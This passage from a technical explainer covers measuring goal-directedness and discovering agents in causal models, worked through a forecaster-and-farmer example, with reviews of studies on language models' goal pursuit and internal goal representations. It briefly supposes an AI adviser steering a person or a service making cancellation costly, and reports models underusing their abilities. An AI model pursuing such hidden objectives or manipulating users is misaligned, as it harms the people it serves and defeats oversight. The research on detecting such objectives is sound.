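The last row also limits when we can say that an objective lies entirely in the person. If the experimenter always holds the client's rule fixed, the client will appear to be the only agent, even if the service has learned to write reports that make cancelling costly.

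## Measuring how far the predictor, the person and the pair pursue an outcome

The discovery algorithms only determine whether a variable is a decision. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is a numerical score, which an analyst can calculate for the forecaster, the farmer or both together. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues defined MEG in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. They built on Dennett's intentional stance, so a system scores higher for a goal the better that goal predicts its behaviour.

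### A mouse and a piece of cheese

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor. Cheese is to the left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can smell which side it is on. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its assumed utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

To say what behaviour this utility predicts, the analyst needs a model that also covers imperfect mice. For each average utility the mouse could achieve, the analyst takes the policy that achieves it with the most randomness, or entropy, so that the model assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of success. With a single decision, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to

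exp(β × expected utility of the option)

where β is called the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it goes to the cheese more reliably. A negative β describes a mouse that avoids the cheese.

The analyst then picks the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here β is log 2 (using natural logarithms), which gives the two directions weights of 2 and 1/2. The model therefore assigns the correct direction a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50 under this model, and log ½ = −0.69 under a model that picks directions by coin toss. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum with two options.

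In general, the score of a policy π for a utility U is

MEG<sub>U</sub>(π) = max E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>D</sub> ( log π<sup>m</sup>(D | Pa<sub>D</sub>) − log (1/n<sub>D</sub>) ) ]

The sum is over the decisions D, and the maximum is over the maximum entropy policies π<sup>m</sup> for U. Pa<sub>D</sub> is what the agent observes before making decision D, and n<sub>D</sub> is the number of options it has.

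MacDermott and colleagues prove three properties:

- The score lies between 0 and the sum of log n<sub>D</sub> over all decisions. Random behaviour scores 0, and behaviour that is uniquely best or uniquely worst for U scores the maximum.
- Multiplying U by any number except 0, or adding a constant, leaves the score unchanged.
- If no decision can affect U, the score is 0.

The second property comes from fitting β. If the analyst doubles the utility scale, the best β halves and the predictions stay the same. If β were fixed at 1, the same doubling would raise the average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018 for a mouse that always reached the cheese.

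### Scores for the forecaster, the farmer and the pair

Suppose the forecaster reports the weather correctly on 90 per cent of days, and the farmer follows the forecast 80 per cent of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The action then suits the weather on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of days. (The calculations for this pair apply the published definition but are not from the paper.)

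To score the forecaster for well-timed action, the analyst holds the farmer's rule fixed. A true forecast leads to success 80 per cent of the time and a false one 20 per cent, so the utility favours telling the truth, and some β predicts exactly 90 per cent truthful forecasts. The score is

log 2 + 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.37

If the forecaster's rule is fixed instead, following the forecast succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The farmer's 80 per cent gives the same result as the mouse's, 0.19.

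These scores measure how strongly the evidence favors the goal-directed model over a coin toss. Over ten days, the forecasts are typically about 40 times as probable under the goal-directed model as under a coin toss, and the farmer's actions are about 7 times as probable.

The pair's score takes both decisions together. The action succeeds when the forecast is true and the farmer follows it, or when it is false and the farmer does the opposite. For a given success rate above one half, the most random policy divides the errors equally, so that the forecaster is truthful and the farmer obedient with the same probability p. The best-fitting p is 0.85, midway between 0.9 and 0.8, and the score is

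2 log 2 + 1.7 log 0.85 + 0.3 log 0.15 = 0.54

This calculation assumes rules that treat rainy and dry days alike, but allowing lopsided rules would not change the result. Suppose the forecaster in the model were right on 90 per cent of dry days and 80 per cent of rainy ones, instead of 85 per cent of both. Its entropy would fall by 0.010, while the farmer's could rise by at most about 0.002 at the same success rate. Symmetric policies have the highest entropy at every success rate. Each rate has two such policies, because a forecaster that is usually wrong, paired with a farmer who usually does the opposite of what it recommends, succeeds equally often. The definition uses whichever policy predicts best. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the maximum entropy policy is unique, but only for Markov decision processes, and this pair is not one because the farmer cannot see the weather.

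| Whose decisions | MEG for well-timed action | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| The farmer's | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.54 | 1.39 |

A score measures how regular a party's choices are, not how much they achieve, so the table does not give the forecaster two-thirds of the credit. If the farmer followed the forecast only 51 per cent of the time, the forecaster would still score 0.37, even though the action would suit the weather on just 50.8 per cent of days. The forecaster's score drops to 0 only when the farmer follows the forecast exactly half the time, so that the forecasts make no difference. The separate scores also add up to 0.56 rather than the pair's 0.54, because the joint model has to predict both parties with a single error rate. The pair's score depends on how the modeller draws the pair. Drawn as a single decision that succeeds on 74 per cent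 of days, the same pair scores 0.12.

### Accuracy or a good crop

The forecaster also scores 0.37 for accuracy alone, with utility 1 for a true forecast and 0 for a false one. The best possible prediction of a 90-to-10 choice gives those same odds, so this behaviour cannot score more than 0.37 for any goal. Accuracy and a good crop both reach that limit because each gives a true forecast the same advantage over a false one on rainy days as on dry days. MEG therefore cannot distinguish between the two goals as long as the farmer tends to follow the forecasts.

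If the forecaster stays truthful, it still scores 0.37 for the crop when the farmer does the opposite of what the forecast suggests 80 per cent of the time. This change in the farmer's behaviour should separate the goals, since the truth then harms the crop, but a negative β fits the forecaster's behaviour perfectly. A negative β would also fit a forecaster that was trying to ruin the harvest.

MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote that this can be remedied by making the score negative when the policy does worse than random behaviour. They use the unsigned version for simplicity, but here the sign matters because it distinguishes pursuing the outcome from working against it.

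| Forecaster | Farmer | Signed score for accuracy | Signed score for the crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful on 90% of days | Follows 80% of the time | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Truthful on 90% of days | Does the opposite 80% of the time | 0.37 | −0.37 |
| Lies on 90% of days | Does the opposite 80% of the time | −0.37 | 0.37 |

The experimenter still has to retrain the forecaster after changing the farmer, as in the earlier adaptation test. Having the farmer ignore the forecasts works less well because, although the crop score becomes 0, a forecaster trained for the crop would then have no incentive to stop giving truthful forecasts.

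### When the goal is unknown

An analyst may suspect that a system is trying to influence a variable without knowing in which direction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore also define MEG for a set of target variables as the highest score that any utility function of those variables gets.

The forecaster's score depends on which variables are chosen as targets. It scores 0 when the target is the farmer's action alone, because its forecasts favour sowing on dry days and waiting on rainy ones, and no fixed preference for either action predicts that pattern. It scores 0.37 when the targets are the weather and the farmer's action together.

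A theorem about pseudo-terminal goals explains part of this pattern. Suppose that once some intermediate variables are known, the decisions give no further information about a target. Then the system scores at least as high for the intermediate variables as for the target. With the forecaster as the system and the crop as the target, the weather and the farmer's action together meet this condition, but the farmer's action alone does not, because the forecast also carries information about the weather.

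The theorem implies that a system that pursues an outcome next week will also appear to pursue whatever leads to it tomorrow, so an analyst need not look far into the future for evidence of a goal. But MEG therefore cannot distinguish means from ends. The farmer scores at least as high for well-timed sowing as for the income it brings, even if only the income matters to them. The discovery algorithms distinguish the two by testing whether the farmer still responds when paid a flat fee.

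### The CliffWorld experiments

For Markov decision processes, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that raises β when the observed policy earns more than the model's policy and lowers it when the observed policy earns less. If the utility is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network, which it adjusts along with β. This search can stop at a suboptimal solution, so its result is only a lower bound.

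They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30 per cent of moves, wind pushes it one square further up. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

The first experiment used policies that choose at random with probability ε and otherwise take the best action.

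| ε | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as behaviour becomes more random. The known-utility score is low even at ε = 0.1, probably because the model assigns a much lower probability to mistakes that lose a lot of utility than to mistakes that lose little, whereas these policies make both equally often. The neural network can learn another utility that fits such mistakes better.

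The second experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Known utility | Unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Success is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would do well, so the known-utility score falls at first, though it rises slightly from three squares to four. The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, which looks like the pursuit of a narrower goal. In the first row, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. A search that considered the true reward would have found at least 37.8, so the unknown-utility score in this row is only a lower bound and is below the true value.

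### Limits, and a comparison with agent discovery

The choice of variables can make a goal-directedness score meaningless. If the targets include a system's own actions, any deterministic policy can get the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. A system may also score low because the targets omit the variable it pursues. The researchers advise treating a score as the evidence that a given set of variables provides, so a low score does not rule out a goal.

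Scores also depend on the situations in which the analyst observes the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different situations from then on and get very different scores. Computing MEG requires running other policies in the same environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough, and large environments may require too much computation.

MacDermott and colleagues compare their measure, MEG, with Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithm. MEG needs no mechanism variables, gives a degree instead of a yes or no, and treats a utility as a hypothesis about the system instead of a variable in it. They also consider it easier to apply. The main drawback they see is that a score may not hold outside the observed conditions. They suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might help. The signed scores for the obedient and the contrary farmer are a small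 example of this. The intervention separates accuracy from the crop, and MEG measures how closely the behaviour fits each.

### Whether there is anything objective to measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern extreme cases. If the corridor contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good, so they argue that a mouse wandering at random counts as pursuing cheese. The same applies if the mouse is a stone that cannot move, or if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives 0 in all three cases because every available policy has the same expected utility. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the missing cheese but reply that 0 is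 then also the highest possible score. On MEG's scale, 0 just means that the behaviour provides no evidence that the mouse is pursuing cheese, though their point would be a serious problem for a measure of the share of the maximum achieved.

Their objection about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from others, and adding further conditions produces more goals that fit the same behaviour. The forecaster's equal scores for accuracy and the crop are an example of this problem. An experiment can distinguish any two goals that would lead to different behaviour in some situation, but the experimenter has to think of both goals first.

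Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that analysts can find goals inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They argue that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, and recommend observing how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations of several agents. They accept that the existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if researchers state the assumptions behind them.

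Their remaining objection is that MEG treats everything outside the measured system as a fixed environment, which matters for a predictor and a person. In their example, two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other, so each mouse's best move depends on the other's rule. The analyst can avoid this problem with the farmer and the forecaster by holding each rule fixed in turn, but not with an adviser and a client who keep adapting to each other.

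### When a joint score is misleading

Jørgensen and colleagues point out that neither MEG nor similar measures formally cover collective agents, whose members observe and do different things. In their example, two agents share a goal, and each chooses 0 or 1. Each receives a reward of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if they differ. Like the reader and the book program, they can settle on a worse outcome (here, both choosing 0) than a single agent would choose.

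Calculating MEG both for each agent separately and for the pair jointly shows the difference, though their paper does not do this. When the pair settles on 0, each agent scores the maximum of 0.69 with the other's choice fixed, but their joint score is only about 0.31 out of a possible 1.39. When the pair settles on 1, the joint score is 1.39. Two agents can therefore each pursue the shared goal perfectly and still have a low joint score.

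Jørgensen and colleagues show that the single-agent model would be valid if each agent instead chose assuming that the other would adapt to its choice. Whether a predictor and a person form one agent can thus depend on how each reasons about the other, as well as on their objectives.

Their own measure of collective agency checks predictions across many interventions. In the pollution simulation, it gave the best result for a voting system whose payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly. Under this system, treating each country as one agent cut the prediction error by 95.0 per cent, somewhat more than under median voting.

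### Separating effort from ability

A poor forecaster may have the goal of accuracy and lack the skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that measures such as MEG mix the two, and propose

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the system's abilities − random performance)

A score of 1 means the system fully uses its abilities, and a negative score means it does worse than chance.

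In the running example, suppose the forecaster could be right every day and the farmer could follow every forecast. The forecaster then scores (0.74 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.8 for the crop, the farmer 0.6 and the pair 0.48. The forecaster also scores 0.8 for accuracy, so the two goals are as hard to distinguish with this measure as with MEG. If the farmer does the opposite of the forecast 80 per cent of the time, the truthful forecaster's crop score becomes −0.8, without a separate rule about signs. If the forecaster's instrument limits it to 90 per cent accuracy, its original score of 0.8 rises to 1.

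In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models on stacking virtual blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure heights any number of times, but each measurement had a random error. They estimated each model's ability by giving it the component tasks separately, such as measuring a single block, and then simulated how well it would do if it used that ability fully.

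Most models fell short of using their full abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably repeat its measurements, but then measured each block only once and built a poor tower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests a fairly stable trait. Encouragement in the prompt helped only a little.

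The test assumes that models try harder on small tasks than on large ones. It measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A low score could come from a competing goal, such as a trained preference for short answers, but it wouldn't show what that goal is. The test would show whether an adviser works hard at the assigned forecast, but not whether the adviser is also steering the person.

Later tests grade other aspects of goal pursuit. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) surveys criteria for agents, including a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that is based partly on how American courts treat intent. On the test's scale for purpose, purely reactive behaviour gets level 0 and a system that keeps its goals within a single context gets level 2.

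### Looking inside the model

A forecaster's mistaken beliefs can also hide its goal. One trained to bring about a good crop might not have learned that the farmer now does the opposite of its forecasts. It would then keep forecasting truthfully, and its signed scores would match those of a forecaster that pursued only accuracy.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such cases in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through text-based mazes. They trained a small network to reconstruct the model's map of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. But the maps were blurry, and the model's moves fitted the real maze better overall than they fitted the most likely map, so some of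 the apparent false beliefs may be errors in the reconstruction.

The same model sometimes moved towards objects that only looked like goals. It picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves in those mazes took it closer to the key. An analyst who included the key among MEG's targets might detect this tendency, but one who measured only progress to the exit would just see a less capable agent.

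Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, used the same model and a choice formula like MEG's, but fixed β at 1 and estimated the value of each position from the model's moves. They split the expected loss from a move into the loss from not choosing the best move given the model's apparent beliefs and the loss from not knowing its exact situation. When the model reasoned before moving, the first loss fell from 0.467 to 0.268 and the second rose from 0.214 to 0.314. Its moves fitted its beliefs better, although those beliefs had become harder to read. The estimated values predicted only 45.2 per cent of moves in unfamiliar positions, against 25 per cent for guessing among four directions, so they are a rough guide to the model's preferences.

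Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, provide evidence that goals can leave a readable trace inside a model. They studied a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, working through a list of small programming tasks. In 122 of its attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, they found a signal for the next task before the model had begun to write the code. They could turn the signal into a correct plain-English description more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens (short pieces of text) ahead. When they copied the signal from a Python program into a C++ one, the model carried out the same task in C++ up to 96 per cent of the time.

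Rajcic and Søgaard's classifiers had to recognise a goal from the weights of many separate networks, whereas Sen Sharma and colleagues read and altered the activity of a single network as it ran. Sen Sharma and colleagues' result shows that the earlier failure does not extend to every kind of probe. But the model also holds the information outside these 122 heads, since cutting them off from the instructions left its performance largely intact, while cutting off a wider set of 250 reduced it sharply.

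The prompts also listed every task in advance, so the experimenters knew what the signal should represent. Someone testing a forecaster for an unstated objective involving the harvest would not have such a list. They could still copy the signal from a forecaster facing an obedient farmer into one facing a contrary farmer, and see whether the forecasts changed from false to true.

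## The same system drawn with different variables

Merging the crop adviser with the farmer turned two agents into one, and a goal-directedness score can change with the variables an analyst measures. The discovery algorithms' labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a thermometer.

### The thermometer

A designer draws a blueprint, B. A workshop builds a thermometer, T, from it, and C is whether the thermometer reads correctly. The arrows run B → T → C.

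Suppose a modeller includes all three variables. The designer would draw a different blueprint if the workshop read blueprints by another convention (a change to T̃) or if people measured temperature on another scale (a change to C̃). Only the arrow from C̃ is terminal, because the designer would not care how the workshop read blueprints if the thermometers had no effect on whether readings were correct. Other modellers may leave out the blueprint or the reading.

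| Variables included | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| B, T and C | B | C |
| T and C | T | C |
| B and T | B | T |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first drawing, a decision in the second and a utility in the third. Kenton and colleagues say that these are consistent because T̃ means different things. When the drawing includes the blueprint, T̃ is how the workshop turns a blueprint into an instrument. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change that if the designer's rule stays fixed. When the drawing omits the blueprint, T̃ is which thermometers get built, so it includes the designer's work and changes with the scale.

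In the third drawing, nothing depends on T, so the experimenter has no later effects to cut off when testing the designer's response to the workshop's convention. The arrow from T̃ therefore counts as terminal.

### Redrawing the forecaster and the farmer

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines three ways to simplify a causal model. Marginalisation removes variables and links their causes directly to their effects. A variable merge turns several variables into one, and a value merge treats several values of a variable as the same.

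The table applies the first two to the forecaster that engineers retrain to match the weather. These redrawings and the examples below about forecasters and farmers are not from the papers.

| Drawing | Decisions and their utilities | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| All six variables | A for R, H for U | 2 |
| Without U, the farmer's utility | A for R, H for Y | 2 |
| Without H, the farmer's action | A for R, Y for U | 2 |
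| A and H merged | The merged decision for R and U | 1 |
| Without R, the forecaster's score | H for U | 1 |

When the drawing leaves out the farmer's utility, the farmer still responds when a new seed coating changes Ỹ. In the full drawing, an experimenter could stop this response by paying the farmer a flat fee. In the smaller drawing, Y has no effects to cut off, so the response meets the first condition for a terminal edge. It also meets the second, because the farmer stops responding if sowing no longer affects the crop, and so Y becomes the utility.

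If the diagram omits the farmer's action, Y depends directly on the weather and the forecast, and Ỹ combines the farmer's rule with the field's response to sowing. If the experimenter reverses the farmer's payoffs, the farmer does the opposite of each forecast and Y falls from 1 to 0. This response stops under a flat fee, so the arrow from Ũ to Ỹ is terminal and Y becomes a decision. A new coating changes nothing in this diagram, because the farmer adapts and Y stays at 1. The field seems to produce whatever outcome pays. Calling Y a decision is odd, but no worse than calling the thermometer one, since someone did choose the outcome.

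If the forecast and action are merged, the merged rule responds to both the score and the farmer's payoffs. The arrows for these two responses are terminal and share a decision, so Algorithm 2 finds one agent that maximises R + U. This one-agent model correctly predicts the system's behaviour when the experimenter reverses either payoff, but not when the score becomes a flat amount. The forecaster then has no reason to prefer any rule and may say "dry" every day, which leaves the farmer right only half the time. A single agent would instead keep matching its action to the weather to earn U.

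Leaving out R as well removes this problem, because the diagram can no longer represent a change to the score. The merged agent then behaves like the forecaster and farmer together, as long as the forecaster is always right. If the forecaster is right on only 90 per cent of days and the chance of rain falls to 5 per cent, the farmer sows every day, whereas a single agent that saw the weather would wait on rainy days.

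**Without the forecaster's score.** Kenton and colleagues write that if a utility is missing from the model, its direct causes that are in the model are labelled as utilities instead. This works for U, whose only direct cause is Y. It doesn't work for R, whose direct causes are the forecast itself and the weather, which the forecast cannot affect. Without R, nothing in the model changes the forecaster's rule, so the forecast becomes a chance variable. An engineer without access to the training score would therefore identify only the farmer as an agent.

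The bank's forecaster also no longer counts as an agent if the diagram leaves out its score. It still responds when the experimenter changes how runs affect the bank, but it does so even when depositors ignore it, because it still has to predict the outcome. The arrow therefore fails the second condition. A forecaster trained to make the bank fail would stop responding once depositors ignored it, so it would still count as an agent, with Y as its utility. A diagram without the score can therefore omit an agent that pursues accuracy while still showing one that pursues an outcome.

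### Is agency relative to a frame?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring a system's agency requires choosing a reference frame. The paper starts from four conditions for agency: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. It argues that judging whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that the system itself does not settle.

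They illustrate the boundary with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. An observer could count the stick as part of the person or not. For the goal, they point out that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A fixed policy that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in the policy does.

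For the source of action, they rely on Kenton and colleagues' remark that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. They claim that in some cases one plausible choice reveals an agent and another does not. The example of the missing score establishes this. If the farmer sows purely out of habit, the forecaster is the only agent, and it disappears when the modeller leaves out R. The thermometer example does not establish the claim, because all three drawings contain an agent.

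Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical, and they neither formally define a frame nor give a proof. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong when the goal is to locate an objective. Two modellers who disagree about whether Y is a decision can still agree on what the farmer does when the payoffs are reversed. A diagram can also be wrong, as the merged diagram was about the flat score.

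The purpose of the analysis narrows the choice further. An engineer who can retrain the forecaster but not the farmer needs a drawing that separates them, even if a merged drawing predicts the crop equally well. The forecaster's boundary is harder to settle, because the objective an experimenter finds depends on whether the forecaster includes its training run or the firm that chose its score. No experiment inside one boundary can show that another is mistaken. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power could be one criterion.

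### What counts as a mechanism

Choosing variables includes deciding which of them are mechanisms. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that Kenton and colleagues' method needs someone to label these by hand. Leventov goes further and denies that the method is a valid way to discover agents from empirical data. One reason, which Carey also gives, is that the formalism does not specify how to tell a mechanism from an ordinary variable. Another is that if nobody can change a mechanism, and it is observable only through its ordinary variable, it could be whatever the modeller imagines.

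Kenton and colleagues answer the first point with the derivation from repeated play that Everitt cited in reply to Carey. The derivation merges two rounds of a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses an option and receives a reward. In the merged graph, X is the choice and U is the reward. Observing X̃ means observing the second-round rule, while intervening on X̃ means setting the rule in both rounds. A terminal edge runs from Ũ to X̃, so X is a decision and U is a utility.

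To add detail to the paper's example, suppose the algorithm tries the left arm first, stays with it if it gives a reward, and otherwise switches to the right. Two rounds are too few for this algorithm to pass the test for a decision, because it responds to the rewards even when its choice makes no difference. It stays left if both arms give a reward and switches to the right if neither does. The arrow therefore fails the second condition, and X is not a decision. An algorithm that tried both arms before settling on one, and chose left after a tie, would pass.

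For the farmer, the forecast, the action and the outcome are new each day, while the farmer's rule carries over and changes with experience. This division is less clear if sowing gradually exhausts the soil, because the way the field responds then depends on the farmer's earlier rule. That dependence adds an arrow from H̃ to Ỹ, which is a non-decision mechanism. A similar arrow made the recommender's diagram unreliable.

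Repetition also doesn't help much with a bank run that happens only once. Even over many rounds, learning may never reach an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues note that several systems learning together can cycle through strategies indefinitely, and that their models describe equilibria, not the learning that leads to them.

Leventov also objects that people can change their rules within a single interaction. A farmer who sees black clouds after a forecast of "dry" may stop trusting the forecaster before noon, whereas the bandit's rule changes only between rounds. The modeller could add the clouds as something the farmer observes. The farmer then has one rule all day, which is to follow the forecast unless black clouds contradict it. The apparent change of rule becomes a response to an input, so it is no longer evidence of agency. A modeller faces the same choice with a language model's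 prompt, which can be treated as a change to the model's rule or as an input to a fixed rule.

Mechanisms are hard to change partly for practical reasons. Engineers can edit the forecaster's score and retrain it, and an experimenter can pay the farmer differently, but nobody can set the chance of rain. To vary it, the experimenter would have to move to a drier region or use a simulation. Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to make clear how to measure and change every mechanism. They also allow thought experiments, which can reveal that a diagram is badly drawn, as they did for the actor-critic system, but cannot show that a real farmer would respond.

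### Does the presence of an agent survive simplification?

In the online discussion of the paper, Kenton suggested coarse-graining the variables when there are too many to test. Kenton expected this to preserve whether a system contains any agents, but not how many it contains or which variables are decisions and utilities. Kenton said there were no results on this conjecture yet. It conflicts with Abel and colleagues' claim that an agent can be found under one plausible choice of variables but not under another.

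There seems to be no published proof of the whole conjecture. Jørgensen and colleagues' theorem about merging components with fixed rules supports half of it, the claim that simplification does not create an agent where there was none. The theorem requires the simplified model to keep different inputs to the merged decision distinct, and a value merge can violate this requirement.

Suppose a forecaster with fixed weights outputs "clear", "cloudy" or "rain", and a farmer sows out of habit only when the output is "clear". A modeller records both "clear" and "cloudy" as "dry". If the two are equally common, the farmer sows on half of the "dry" days. If the climate changes and "cloudy" becomes three times as common as "clear", the farmer sows on only a quarter of the "dry" days, and so appears to have adapted even though the habit is the same.

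Under Jørgensen and colleagues' definition, this farmer is a non-trivial agent with a constant utility in the simplified model, because the farmer's behaviour differs between settings. Kenton and colleagues' test avoids this mistake because the apparent response continues even if sowing has no effect on the crop, so the arrow is not terminal.

The other half, that simplification never hides the last agent, is false without further conditions. When the forecaster is paired with a habitual farmer, the forecaster is the only agent, and it disappears if the modeller leaves out its score. When the forecaster has fixed weights, the farmer is the only agent, and leaving out both Y and U hides the farmer. Nothing in the model then depends on sowing, so the experimenter has no effects to cut off. The farmer therefore keeps responding, and no arrow into H̃ can meet the second condition.

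Kenton and colleagues say that the model must include the agent's utility or a variable on a path to it. This requirement rules out both examples, but not the bank's forecaster. If the model omits the forecaster's score, it still meets the requirement, because it includes the depositors' action and the bank's failure, which lie on a path from the forecast to the score. But the forecaster is no longer identified as an agent, because the forecast also affects the score directly. A safer version of the conjecture would require the model to include every agent's utility. Jørgensen and colleagues list as future work a theory that predicts when collective agency emerges.

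Even if someone proved that a simplified diagram of the forecaster and the farmer contains an agent whenever the detailed one does, we still would not know whether the objective belongs to the forecaster or to the pair. The agent could be the forecaster in one diagram and the pair in the other.

### What a modeller should report

Another team can check the claim that the objective lies in the farmer only if they know which diagram and experiments it came from. The modeller should report at least the following.

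| What to report | Example for the forecaster and the farmer |
|---|---|
| Which relevant variables the model leaves out, and whether they stayed constant | The price of seed, which stayed constant |
| What each mechanism includes | Ã includes the training run but not the firm that chose the score |
| How the experimenter changed each mechanism, and which changes were only imagined | Reversed the score and retrained the forecaster; imagined a wetter climate |
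| How long each party had to adapt, and whether its rule settled | Ten training runs for the forecaster and one season for the farmer; both settled |
| What stayed fixed during each change | The farmer followed a script while the forecaster retrained |
| If the modeller merged variables, which real change each change in the merged model stands for | Reversing the pair's payoff means reversing the farmer's pay and leaving the score alone |

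If outsiders cannot see the score, they should say that their diagram could not have revealed a forecaster that pursues accuracy.

The modeller should also state the verdict as a list of how the system responds to specific changes. For example, with the farmer following a script, the retrained forecaster reversed its forecasts when engineers reversed the score, and kept them the same when the seed coating or the script changed. Another team could repeat those experiments or try a change the first team missed. If the forecaster began to lie once the script told the farmer to do the opposite of every forecast, the verdict that it pursues only accuracy would be wrong.
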